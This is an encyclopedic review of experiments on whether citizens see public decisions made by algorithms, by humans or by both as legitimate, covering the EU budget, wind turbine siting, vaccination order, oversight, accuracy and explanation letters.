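# Experiments on whether citizens see political decisions by algorithms as legitimate

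## What perceived legitimacy means and how experiments measure it

Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a decision, or the process behind it, as proper and deserving of support. Since 2019, social scientists have run experiments to test whether people still see public decisions as legitimate when an algorithm helps make them or makes them alone. An algorithm here is a computer system that uses data to produce a recommendation or a decision. Some participants read a short account of a decision made by politicians, while others read about one made by a computer, and all of them then answer questions about it. The best-known of these experiments, published in 2020, dealt with the budget of the European Union (EU).

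Governments have a practical reason to care whether citizens see their decisions as legitimate. In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2007) described legitimacy by its function, which is to lead people to comply voluntarily with decisions they did not want. Where people don't believe the government is legitimate, the state has to rely on expensive controls and sanctions, and perhaps on repressing dissent. Many surveys have found that people who think the authorities' procedures are just also think better of the political system, and Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2023) pooled 69 samples with 50,814 respondents to measure how strong that link is. One reason to run experiments as well as surveys is that the link can also run the other way, since someone who already likes the government will probably judge its procedures kindly.

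Acceptance matters most among people who did not get the decision they wanted. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied this "losers' consent" with 181 participants, who all saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences of the policy questions, and participants who explored a display of those experiences rated the decisions as more legitimate.

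### A standard and a belief

Lawyers and philosophers use "legitimacy" for a standard that a decision meets or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For government agencies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review, and treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient. German constitutional law is stricter, as the legal scholar Christoph Engel explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A public act must be based on a decision of parliament, and the official responsible for it must hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back to the voters. A computer program holds no office, so it is hard to reconcile with these requirements, even if citizens think highly of it.

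The experiments measure whether people believe a decision is legitimate, not whether it meets a normative standard. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, draws the same distinction between normative theories, which set the criteria a democracy ought to meet, and empirical ones, which concern how far people consider it legitimate. Belief and standard can diverge for ordinary reasons. The public may never hear of good government or may fail to notice bad government, as Engel points out, and most public problems have several solutions that favour different groups, so solving a problem does not win everyone over. An experiment might show that citizens would resent a lawful and well-designed system, or that they would welcome an unlawful one, so its results do not settle whether the state ought to use the system.

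### Input, output and throughput

When a town council redraws its bus routes, a resident could approve or disapprove on three grounds, and political scientists have a name for each.

Two of the names, input legitimacy and output legitimacy, go back to Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998). Scharpf started from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people, and asked why either should create a duty to obey. Government by the people gives decisions input legitimacy, meaning that they deserve obedience because they come from the preferences of those who must live with them. In the experiments, input legitimacy is the belief that citizens could take part in the decision or influence it. The bus plan has it if residents think that their votes and their complaints at the public meeting could have moved a route. Government for the people gives decisions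 output legitimacy, meaning that they deserve obedience because they serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone.

Researchers usually divide output legitimacy into goal attainment and decision favourability. Goal attainment is the belief that the decision process will achieve its stated aims. Decision favourability is how far a respondent accepts the decision, agrees with it and is satisfied with it. A pensioner may believe that a transport plan will shorten journeys to work, as intended, but still reject it because it removes the stop outside her door.

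Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the decision-making process. It depends on whether officials work competently, answer for what they do, publish their information and stay open to the groups they consult. Schmidt argued that good results can make up for thin participation, and the reverse, but that a good process can make up for neither, while a corrupt or biased process discredits both. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and in Schmidt's account the scandal obscured what that Commission had achieved. If the argument carries over to algorithms, a bad process would reduce an algorithm's legitimacy more than a good process would increase it.

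The three beliefs are hard to separate in practice. Engel describes a laboratory experiment, run with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, in which participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay a little to replace a random choice of recipient with one they could influence. The more influence a rule gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax, which looks like a preference for input legitimacy. But most of them also believed, correctly, that the others would choose recipients they could accept. Engel concluded that participants wanted a say largely to get the result they liked.

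### What an algorithm might lose or gain

Suppose the council buys software that designs bus networks from ticket sales and traffic counts. The council can ignore it and draw the routes itself, which is a human-only decision. It can let the software set the routes without anyone's approval, which is an algorithm-only decision. Or it can have the software propose a network for the councillors to approve or reject, which is a hybrid decision. Research papers often abbreviate these to HDM, ADM and HyDM.

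Researchers had good reason to expect algorithms to reduce input legitimacy. Residents can vote a councillor out, but they have no similar control over software, and usually no say over its data or its criteria for a good network. People who rarely use a ticket card may not appear in the data. Private firms also build most of the advanced systems, so some public power moves to companies, as Engel notes of AI in law-making. A weaker argument in favour of algorithms is that ticket data record the habits of people who would never come to a public meeting, though probably few residents would regard that as having a voice.

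Expectations about throughput conflicted. Complex models are opaque even to experts, and someone who has lost a bus stop may not know whom to ask why. Engel remarks that human brains are no easier to inspect, but that people have thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another. But machines also have a reputation for objectivity. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, write that people may think an algorithm is neutral and free of personal bias, or they may think it is discriminatory and feel that it treats them as a mere data point.

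Hermstrüwer and Langenbach caution that people's perception of an algorithm's accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy. Algorithms regularly beat human experts in prediction tasks, and people who know this might expect better bus routes from them. For this reason, algorithms seemed most likely to be judged legitimate on their output. But a resident may well doubt that software understands what a bus stop means to a village.

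### How the experiments work

Nearly all the studies randomly assign each participant to read one version of the story, so the groups are similar, on average, in age, politics and attitudes toward computers. If the group that read about the software then gives lower ratings, the difference in the text is the likely cause.

In a vignette experiment, participants read a short description of a case. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach wrote vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees in municipalities, each with four kinds of decider: a human, an algorithm, a human who treats the algorithm's assessment as extra information, and a human who mostly follows it. The last two could both be called "hybrid", though they give the human different amounts of influence. Participants judged the procedure without knowing how any case had turned out. They rated the algorithm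 with strong human involvement as the fairest and the fully automatic version as the least fair.

A factorial survey varies several features of the case at once. The bus story could name one of three deciders, give or omit the reasons for the decision, and keep or abolish the reader's own stop, for a total of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. With enough readers for each version, researchers can test whether the decider or the result affects perceived legitimacy more, and whether giving reasons raises it more for a machine than for a council.

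In a conjoint experiment, people compare or rate profiles whose features vary at random. Respondents might see two bus plans that differ in decider, cost and journey time, choose one, and repeat this with several more pairs. If they choose plans from the council 55% of the time and plans from the software 45%, the ten-point gap is the average effect of the decider across the other features that varied. A forced choice only shows which plan people rank higher, so the same split could come from people who liked both plans or from people who detested both.

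Whatever the design, a single question measures an attitude imprecisely, so researchers ask several and combine the answers. Someone who gives 2, 3 and 4 on three five-point statements about the fairness of a process gets a score of 3. Averaging reduces the effect of each question's wording, provided the statements measure the same attitude. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the answers rise and fall together. Some instead estimate a latent variable, the shared attitude that would explain why the answers agree, after removing the noise specific to each question. Goal attainment is an exception because beliefs about a decision's several goals need not move together. A bus plan may shorten journeys without improving air quality, for example, so a plain average serves as a summary of those beliefs.

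*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom, measured loss of control by agreement with two statements, one about losing control over important government decisions and one about anonymous forces that decide over people's lives. Many people would agree with both regardless of the experiment. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, so differences between groups are still informative, but the level of the scores means little. The standard items for throughput legitimacy, which measure whether respondents found the process fair, appropriate and satisfactory, are also much coarser than Schmidt's theory, since they capture accountability only if respondents happen to think of it.

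Fixed questions also do not reveal people's reasons. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* asked participants to explain in their own words why an AI decision in a vignette was fair or unfair. Their answers fell under four themes: the human side of deciding, the data, the effects on society and the tool's properties.

There is some evidence that people answer questions about invented cases sincerely. In a study of income inequality by Hufe, respondents set a real person's monthly earnings, between $500 and $5,700, and answers to unpaid survey questions showed nearly the same views of fairness. This does not establish that such answers predict behavior. Scharpf warned that what people profess is only loosely linked to what they do, so someone who gives an algorithm a low rating may still pay a fine it imposes.

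### What a difference between two groups can show

Suppose 200 people read that the council alone drew the bus routes, and another 200 read that the software alone did. Everyone rates the process from 1 to 5. The mean rating is 2.9 for the council and 2.6 for the software. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, is 1 in each group.

The difference is 0.3. Another sample of 400 people would produce a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much these figures would vary. Here it is √(1²/200 + 1²/200) = 0.1. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the difference, from about 0.1 to 0.5. Researchers call the difference statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the true difference might still be a trivial 0.1 or a considerable 0.5.

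If a third group of 200 read about a hybrid decision and gave it a mean rating of 2.75, that would be 0.15 below the council's mean and 0.15 above the software's. Each difference would have an interval from about −0.05 to 0.35, so neither would be significant. "No significant difference" therefore cannot mean "equal", because the hybrid decision would then be equal to both the human-only and the algorithm-only decisions, which differ from each other.

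The groups are too small to show whether the two arrangements differ. With 200 people in each group, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of about 0.28, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. (This gap is 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 for the four-in-five chance.) If the true gap is 0.15, researchers will miss it about two times in three. To show that two arrangements are practically equal, they must first say what gap would be too small to matter, perhaps 0.1, and then find a confidence interval that lies wholly within 0.1 of zero. Even with 800 people in each group and identical means, the interval would barely fit within that range. A non-significant difference is therefore not enough to show that citizens accept hybrid decisions as readily as human ones.

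### From the single applicant to the whole society

The political experiments grew out of a wider literature on whether people find algorithmic decisions fair. *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), a systematic review by Christopher Starke and three co-authors, covered 58 empirical studies and sorted their findings into four groups: features of the algorithm, features of the person judging, comparisons of human with algorithmic decisions, and the consequences of using algorithms. It found that concepts and measures varied widely between studies, and that almost all the evidence came from Western democracies. The Western focus is a limitation because a 2020 survey of 142 countries, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found large regional differences in trust.

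Studies comparing human and algorithmic decision-makers have produced mixed results. In one of the studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach collect, people thought a human judge was fairer than an algorithmic one. In another, students thought an algorithm was fairer than a human committee for university admissions. In a third, public employees preferred the algorithm for simple tasks and the human for complex tasks that are hard to quantify.

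Most of these cases concern one person, such as a defendant, a student or a claimant, whose stake in the result affects how fair the decision seems to them. In an online experiment with 929 participants by Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how fair people thought an AI system for allocating resources was. An applicant may also have good reason to want a decision-maker who does not know her surname or who her father is, and the decision often involves predicting a fact, such as whether she will finish the degree.

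No such fact determines the right budget or bus network. These decisions divide gains and losses among groups who disagree about the aim, and elected politicians draw their authority from settling such disputes. Citizens might therefore tolerate an algorithm that ranks applicants but object to one that sets priorities for everybody. The opposite is also possible, because a single voter already has almost no influence on a national budget and may not feel that an algorithm takes much away.

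## Experiments comparing politicians, algorithms and the two together

### The EU budget experiment

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, studied how people react when a computer divides the EU's annual budget, which came to €160 billion in 2018. In April 2019 they e-mailed 3,000 members of a German panel of volunteers who answer academic surveys without pay. Of the 612 who finished, they dropped 14 who failed a question about the topic of the text and 26 who answered too quickly, which left 572.

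Every participant read a text of about 250 words, adapted from the EU's website, and saw the same pie chart of the 2018 budget. The texts differed only in how they described the procedure. In the human-only version (182 readers), the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states and the European Parliament debate it, change it where necessary and pass it. In the algorithm-only version (204 readers), computers at the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, gather all available data, and an "artificial intelligence" works out the optimal split within a few hours. The Court audits the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner receive it to sign. In the hybrid version (186 readers), the same computers produce the draft, and the politicians then debate and amend it.

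The algorithm-only budget still passed through an audit and two signatures, and the hybrid let politicians rewrite the computer's proposal, not just approve or reject it. Readers noticed the differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the part politicians played at an average of 4.45 for the human-only version, 3.41 for the hybrid and 2.63 for the algorithm. The last figure is well above the bottom of the scale, and a budget with no human signature might have fared worse.

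The questionnaire used the same five-point scale, from "do not agree" to "agree". For input legitimacy, people rated three statements: that all citizens had the opportunity to participate, that people like them could voice their opinions, and that people like them could influence the process. For goal attainment, they judged whether the process could achieve four goals named in the text: better transport and energy links between countries, a cleaner environment, a more competitive economy and more cross-border research. The questionnaire measured throughput legitimacy and decision favourability with three standard items each.

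### Where the algorithm lost support

Starke and Lünich predicted that politicians would score higher than the algorithm on input and throughput legitimacy, that the algorithm would score higher than politicians on both measures of output legitimacy, and that the hybrid would score highest on output. Six of their twelve predictions held. The algorithm scored lower than politicians on input and throughput, as predicted, but it also scored lower on output.

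| Measure | Human-only mean | Algorithm-only minus human-only | Hybrid minus human-only | Algorithm-only minus hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 1.90 | −0.494* | −0.262* | −0.232* |
| Throughput legitimacy | 2.92 | −0.346* | −0.070 | −0.276* |
| Goal attainment | 3.37 | −0.223* | −0.083 | about −0.14 |
| Decision favourability | 3.15 | −0.347* | 0.025 | −0.372* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap. The means are simple averages, but the gaps (except for goal attainment) come from a latent variable model, so they differ slightly from the differences between the means.

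The hybrid scored detectably lower than politicians alone only on input legitimacy. It scored higher than the algorithm alone on every measure except goal attainment, where the two did not differ detectably. The paper's summary that people saw the algorithm as the least legitimate arrangement on all three dimensions is therefore a little too strong.

The paper's results contain several errors, and it is safer to quote the tables than the text, though the tables also need some care. The text says that the prediction that politicians would beat the hybrid on throughput (H2b) was supported and that the prediction that the hybrid would beat the algorithm (H2c) was rejected, but the figures support H2c and not H2b. The text also gives the gap in goal attainment between algorithm and hybrid as −0.014, although the means are 3.15 and 3.29, and the gap in favourability between politicians and hybrid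 as −0.25, where the table implies −0.025. The p-values, which give the chance of a gap at least this large if there were really none, confirm that the text is wrong in both cases, because the reported 0.151 and 0.809 fit gaps of 0.14 and 0.025. The table wrongly puts the hybrid 0.070 above the politicians on throughput, when the other figures put it 0.070 below. None of these errors changes which gaps are significant.

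### Other explanations for the gaps

The hybrid's lower score on input is hard to explain, because the computer only took over the first draft, which normally comes from the unelected Commission, and Parliament could still change it. Perhaps readers felt that officials at least listen to someone. The wording may also have played a part, since the human-only text called the Parliament "democratically elected" and the hybrid text only named it. The gap was a fraction of a point, and those two words could plausibly shift answers about citizens' influence by that much.

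Politicians also scored low on input, averaging 1.90 on a scale that starts at 1, while the algorithm averaged 1.45. Most respondents evidently thought that citizens had little say over the budget in either case. The algorithm could not score below 1, which limited the gap, so the same questions about a town council with open meetings might produce a wider one.

The texts did not define an "optimal" budget, so a reader who cared about the environment could not know whether the computer would give it any weight. Starke and Lünich relied instead on the popular idea that more data bring better results. The algorithm's low score for goal attainment may therefore reflect doubts about a machine with unknown aims. Publishing the aims could raise the score, or lower it if people disliked them.

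The authors conclude, on thin evidence, that people may see even an algorithm with high-quality results as illegitimate. All three groups saw the same budget, and people were less satisfied with the decision when a computer had made it, so who decides can by itself change how people rate a result. But no group saw a better budget, or any evidence that the computer's budgets worked. Because the experiment never varied the quality of the decision, it cannot show that better quality would fail to win people over. It is also unclear whether participants believed the computer had produced the budget, since the pie chart showed the EU's actual spending.

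All the respondents had volunteered for a research panel, and about 59% had a tertiary education, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in the general population. Starke and Lünich suspect that educated people think better of the EU, which would bias the results in favor of the politicians. Educated people probably also know more about digital technology, which might bias the results for or against the algorithm. Results could also differ by country. In a 2019 poll that Starke and Lünich cite, 43% of people in the Netherlands supported letting AI make policy, compared with 19% in Portugal.

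Two decisions about measurement also affect the numbers. Starke and Lünich had planned to measure throughput with six adjectives but cut "just", "reliable" and "trustworthy" because the statistical model then fitted better. An algorithm might have done comparatively well on "reliable". They also found that people with the same general sense of influence answered the statement about voicing opinions differently depending on the version they had read. They therefore let the model treat that statement separately in each of the three groups, which is reasonable but means that the comparison of input depends mainly on the other two statements.

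### An AI or a citizens' council for siting wind turbines

In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) tested the hybrid again, on a decision where governments might really use one. German law requires 2% of the country's territory to be set aside for wind turbines by 2032, up from 0.5%, and lawsuits from residents and environmental groups hold up many projects. WindGISKI, a German research project, has been developing an AI system to identify suitable sites. The researchers surveyed 1,205 people between 22 July and 3 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They used quotas for age, gender and education, so this sample resembles the German population far more closely than the volunteer panel did.

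In the hybrid version, an AI proposed turbine sites, which needed the regional authority's approval. In the human-only version, a citizens' council selected the areas and the same authority approved them. The experiment had no algorithm-only version. The questions on input, throughput and favourability came from the EU experiment. The goals were more turbines, a secure energy supply and a fair compromise with residents and conservation.

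The table shows how far the hybrid decision scored above or below the human-only decision in each experiment, with 95% confidence intervals. Starke and Lünich published no intervals, so those in the first column were calculated from their score gaps and p-values.

| Measure | EU budget, 2019 | Wind turbines, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.06) | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) |
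| Throughput legitimacy | −0.07 (−0.26 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.09) |
| Goal attainment | −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.10) | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) |
| Decision favourability | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.23) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) |

The pattern is the same in both columns, but the 2022 results are much stronger evidence for it. The 2019 experiment could have failed to detect a loss of a quarter of a point for the hybrid on throughput, as large as its loss on input. The 2022 intervals are a little over half as wide and include losses of up to about 0.1 on throughput and goal attainment and 0.17 on favourability. Lünich and colleagues had predicted no difference on the two output measures and counted the predictions as supported because the gaps were not significant. The narrow intervals support that conclusion better than the lack of significance does.

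Lünich and colleagues say that their second experiment compared two institutional arrangements and did not isolate the effect of AI, so the two input gaps, 0.26 and 0.23, cannot be read as the effect of bringing in an AI. A citizens' council exists to let residents take part, so people who read about one had good reason to agree that "people like me" could contribute their opinions. The AI used data on local acceptance of wind power, which is a much less visible way of being heard. German planners do not routinely set up such councils, and Lünich and colleagues think the gap might shrink or even vanish if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning office. Both arrangements also scored far above the EU's politicians on input, at about 3.0 for the council and 2.8 for the hybrid. This suggests that the procedure around an algorithm matters at least as much as the algorithm, though the samples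 and topics differ too much for a strict comparison.

Respondents also saw a fairly small difference between the versions. They rated the role of technical applications at about 3.6 in the hybrid version and 3.2 in the human-only one, compared with 4.2 and 2.1 on a similar question about automation in the EU experiment. Many readers of the wind text may have hardly noticed the AI, which could help explain the small gaps on throughput and output. A text that emphasized the AI more might have produced larger gaps.

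#### A security threat and prior trust in AI

Half the respondents in each group also read a statement in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Lünich and colleagues wanted to see whether people accept unusual methods more readily in an emergency. In theory, urgency could make people willing to hand work to a machine, but high stakes could make them want a person to hold responsible. The statement had no detectable effect on any measure of legitimacy or on the gap between hybrid and council. For input legitimacy, the estimated change in that gap was 0.02, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.25, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large as the gap itself.

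The summer of 2022 was a difficult time to test this, because Habeck's statement may have told people little that they had not already heard on the news. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and gas supplies were uncertain. People who had not read the statement already rated the role of a security threat at about 2.8 out of 5, and reading it raised this to about 3.4.

Trust in AI did seem to matter. Lünich and colleagues measured it with statements such as "Decisions made by AI are trustworthy", and people who agreed more gave higher ratings on all four measures. Trust also changed the size of the gap between the arrangements on two measures. Each extra point of trust improved the hybrid's rating relative to the council's by 0.12 on throughput and 0.14 on favourability. If one person's trust is 2 and another's is 4, the comparison shifts by about a quarter of a point in the hybrid's favour.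 An average gap of zero could therefore hide a split between people who prefer the hybrid and people who prefer the council.

This finding would be important if it holds up, but the evidence is modest. The p-values were 0.03 and 0.02, and the model included sixteen interactions of this kind, about one of which would be significant by chance. The experiment also did not assign people their level of trust, so a related trait could explain the result. Attitudes to wind power had a much stronger association with the ratings. Each extra point of enthusiasm for turbines went with 0.88 points more favourability, whereas replacing the AI with a citizens' council added 0.06.

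### Vaccines for teachers or prisoners

In early 2021, while Germany was rationing COVID-19 vaccines, Bavaria used a program that gave appointments to older people first. The program assigned younger people at high risk a random age between 80 and 100, so nearly all of them got appointments before people who were actually 80. Lünich and Kieslich (2022) asked in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* whether people care more about who sets the vaccination order or who comes first in it.

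They surveyed 1,602 Germans between 26 March and 12 April 2021, again with quotas for age, gender and education. The 2 × 2 design varied who drew up the plan (an algorithm or the STIKO, the expert commission that advises Germany on vaccination) and whom the plan put first (teachers or prisoners). Both groups faced a high risk of infection, but the public considered teachers more deserving. Before reading the scenario, respondents had rated early vaccination at 4.31 out of 5 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners.

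Lünich and Kieslich measured legitimacy as decision favourability plus one question on whether respondents recognised the decision. They did not measure whether citizens felt they had any influence. Putting prisoners first lowered the score by 0.66 points, from about 3.3 to 2.7. Whether a commission or an algorithm decided made little difference. With teachers first, the estimated score was 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the algorithm.

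In the EU experiment, handing the decision to an algorithm lowered favourability by 0.35 points. One possible reason for the difference is that the algorithm in the vaccination experiment replaced a panel of experts, the STIKO, which citizens don't elect, so they had less control to lose. Another is that the order of vaccination depends partly on medical risk, which people may think a computer can calculate, while a budget is mostly a matter of priorities. Or people may have reacted so strongly to the idea of vaccinating prisoners first that little else affected their answers. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which one mattered.

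The penalty for putting prisoners first was about the same at every level of trust, for both the algorithm and the commission. Lünich and Kieslich had also expected trust to reduce this penalty, because they reasoned that people will put up with a decision they dislike if they trust whoever made it. Trust in the decider had almost no relation to legitimacy, which changed by −0.01 for each extra point of trust. This is surprising, because one would expect people who trust a commission to accept its decisions at least slightly more often, and in the wind experiment trust in AI did go with higher ratings. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

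The paper's abstract lists general trust in algorithmic systems among the influences on legitimacy, but the estimates behind that statement are about whether people think computers are a useful way to distribute vaccines. Each extra point of general trust in AI went with 0.67 points more agreement that they are, and the average respondent was undecided (2.88 out of 5). Someone can think computers are useful for this and still object when software puts prisoners at the front of the queue.

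## Experiments that change the decision, the oversight or the explanation

The EU and wind-power experiments changed who made the decision and kept the decision the same. Other researchers also vary how much depends on the decision, how often such decisions are wrong, who checks them and what reasons people get for them. Almost all of these researchers study administrative decisions, in which an office applies existing rules to a person or a place, rather than laws or budgets. Findings about accuracy in particular may not apply to budgets, which have no single right answer.

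### What is at stake

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had each rate 30 short vignettes. A computer program made the decisions in the vignettes shown to 294 respondents, and a group of people made them in those shown to another 305. Each vignette described one of five decisions and gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. It also named the source of the data and, when a program decided, the form of oversight. Respondents used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

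In the table, importance is the average rating that 400 other people gave for how critical each decision is in someone's life. The next two columns show how far legitimacy fell below that of the pothole decision. The last column shows how many points a program gained when a professional oversaw it, compared with a program whose use the organisation only announced to citizens.

| Decision | Importance | People decide | Program decides | Gain from oversight |
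|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | −8 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| Where police patrol | 42 | −2.5 (not significant) | −7.5 | 16.8 |
| Which schools get funds | 42 | −7.3 | −9.6 | 8.7 |
| Who gets parole | 66 | −9.8 | −13.6 | 19.0 |
| Who gets which health services | 67 | −12.0 | −13.3 | 12.7 |

Algorithms lost legitimacy as decisions became more important, as Waldman and Martin conclude, but human decision-makers lost nearly as much. For health services, the drop was 13.3 points for the algorithm and 12.0 for people, so most of it had little to do with algorithms. Readers learned from every vignette that at least one decision in ten was wrong, and they may find such errors harder to forgive when a patient goes without care than when a pothole stays open. The algorithm lost noticeably more than people did only for patrols and parole, by about five and four points respectively.

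The decisions in the table differ in whom they affect as well as in importance. Potholes, patrols and school funds concern neighbourhoods and districts, while parole and health services concern one person at a time. In experiments within a national US survey, Raviv (2025) found that people accept algorithms more readily when the algorithms judge groups rather than individuals, and when they assist people rather than punish them. Some of the apparent effect of importance could therefore come from judging people individually. Raviv's result also suggests that people would object less to an algorithm for budgets than to one for parole, though the EU experiment shows that they may still object to one for budgets.

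### Oversight and errors

In the vignettes about the program, the organisation either hired a professional to oversee the decision (average score 8.9), notified citizens that a program was deciding (−3.9), or did neither (−26.4). Human deciders averaged −8.7, so a program with an overseer scored higher than people alone.

This comparison favours the program because the human vignettes didn't mention oversight. Human decision-makers might also have scored higher if a professional had checked their work. The score of −26.4 is equally hard to interpret, because participants read that the organisation neither informed citizens nor supervised the program, which few people would call legitimate whatever the technology.

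The gain from oversight is still interesting because the vignettes did not say that the overseer could overrule the program. Waldman and Martin had expected oversight to help least for the highest-stakes decisions, but it added 19 points for parole and almost nothing for potholes. They also report that the type of decision stopped mattering once a program had an overseer, but the only evidence they give is that every p-value was above 0.03, so some differences may have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

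Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered human deciders' scores by 14.8 points and the program's by 10.8. The larger drop for humans is surprising, because psychologists have often found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to prefer a human even when an algorithm performs at least as well. If the human scores fell in a straight line, people and the program scored nearly the same when 10% of their decisions were wrong (about 21 and 18), but people scored well below the program at 50% (about −38 and −26). Perhaps readers expected people to notice that they were getting half their cases wrong.

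The type of data used also affected ratings of human deciders more than ratings of the program. When decisions relied on information about individuals' online browsing instead of data collected for the purpose, ratings fell by 23 points for human deciders and 8 for the program. Waldman and Martin suggest that respondents may doubt that humans can make sense of so much mixed information. Respondents may also have disliked an official reading their browsing history, but Waldman and Martin did not ask them about this.

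The sample is a weakness throughout. About four in ten respondents were between 25 and 34, and Waldman and Martin did not try to make the sample representative of the US population. Respondents also had about 20 seconds per vignette and no definition of "legitimate".

### Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal

In the United Kingdom, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, found that human involvement mattered much less. In December 2019 they ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people, who chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing work visas and parking permits. Officials had little discretion in one parking task, because permits depended on location, and a lot in the other, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the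 chance that respondents chose a system.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

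In the last row, only the figure for visas is significant at the usual 5% level. Horvath and colleagues also report that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25% when officials had much discretion over parking permits. This result is also not significant at that level, though a plausible explanation is that people distrust an official who decides whose needs count. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or the lack of an appeal.

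Horvath and colleagues suggest that citizens may judge legitimacy largely by efficiency and accurate results. The experiment supports this only in part. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts errors from one in five to one in a hundred, and a smaller improvement, from 80% to 90%, had a smaller effect of between 4 and 8 points. Even when human involvement was "none" and the algorithm made 100% of the decision, the description said that an administrator processed the application. No respondent saw a system without a person in it, so the experiment may understate how people react to full automation.

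Preferring a cheap system is also different from believing it is legitimate. When the same respondents rated how fair each system was, removing the option to appeal lowered the ratings about as much as raising the cost to its highest level. The effect of cost is somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists it as a cost to the applicant, while its sample visa question calls it a cost to the government.

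The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. In the American experiment, too, accuracy could outweigh oversight. Replacing a notice with an overseer added about 11 points, roughly as much as lowering the error rate by ten percentage points would have. An appeal is also a way of controlling an algorithm. British respondents cared more about being able to challenge a decision afterwards than about what percentage of it a human had made, perhaps because they could tell little from the percentage about whether anyone would correct a mistake.

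*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments in Finland that tested transparency and human discretion in child protection with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. Both features raised perceived legitimacy, and did so more among the administrators. In *AI in the Public Eye*, however, the researchers had expected citizens to value disclosure of the algorithm more than officials did.

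### Reasons for a refusal

An official letter can also give reasons for a refusal. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 Germans, sampled with quotas for age, gender and education. All participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a graduate who applied for a master's course. Half of the participants saw decision letters signed by a human, while the rest saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

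The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version gave none, and another said only that the office had followed the "applicable regulations". A third listed the general criteria for allocating places. The last two added an explanation of the individual case. One gave the cause, that the centres the mother had chosen were full. The other gave a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

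Without reasons, automated decisions scored about 0.58 points below human ones. The gap fell to 0.17 when the letter gave the individual cause and to 0.21 when it gave the counterfactual, but it stayed at about half a point or more when the letter gave only general criteria or the empty reference to regulations. Individual reasons made human decisions seem fairer too, but the effect was smaller. The individual cause added 1.22 points to automated decisions and 0.82 to human ones. An automated decision with the individual cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision without any reason, so the contents of the letter mattered more than who had made the decision.

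But the three cases differed. In the daycare case, a significant gap remained, of 0.26 points when the explanation gave the cause and 0.36 when it gave the counterfactual. In the university case, the gap almost disappeared (0.06 and 0.08). The refugee results don't support Henning and Langenbach's conclusion that the gap effectively closed there too. The remaining differences of 0.18 and 0.22 were not significant, but the p-value for the difference of 0.18 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.43. The true gap could therefore be nearly as large as the gap of about half a point between human and automated decisions without reasons.

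Counterfactual explanations matter in practice because complex machine-learning systems find correlations and often cannot provide a causal explanation. Across all three cases, the two kinds of individual explanation did about equally well, but in the daycare case the causal one scored higher, perhaps because the counterfactual sounded as if the office were blaming the mother for her choices.

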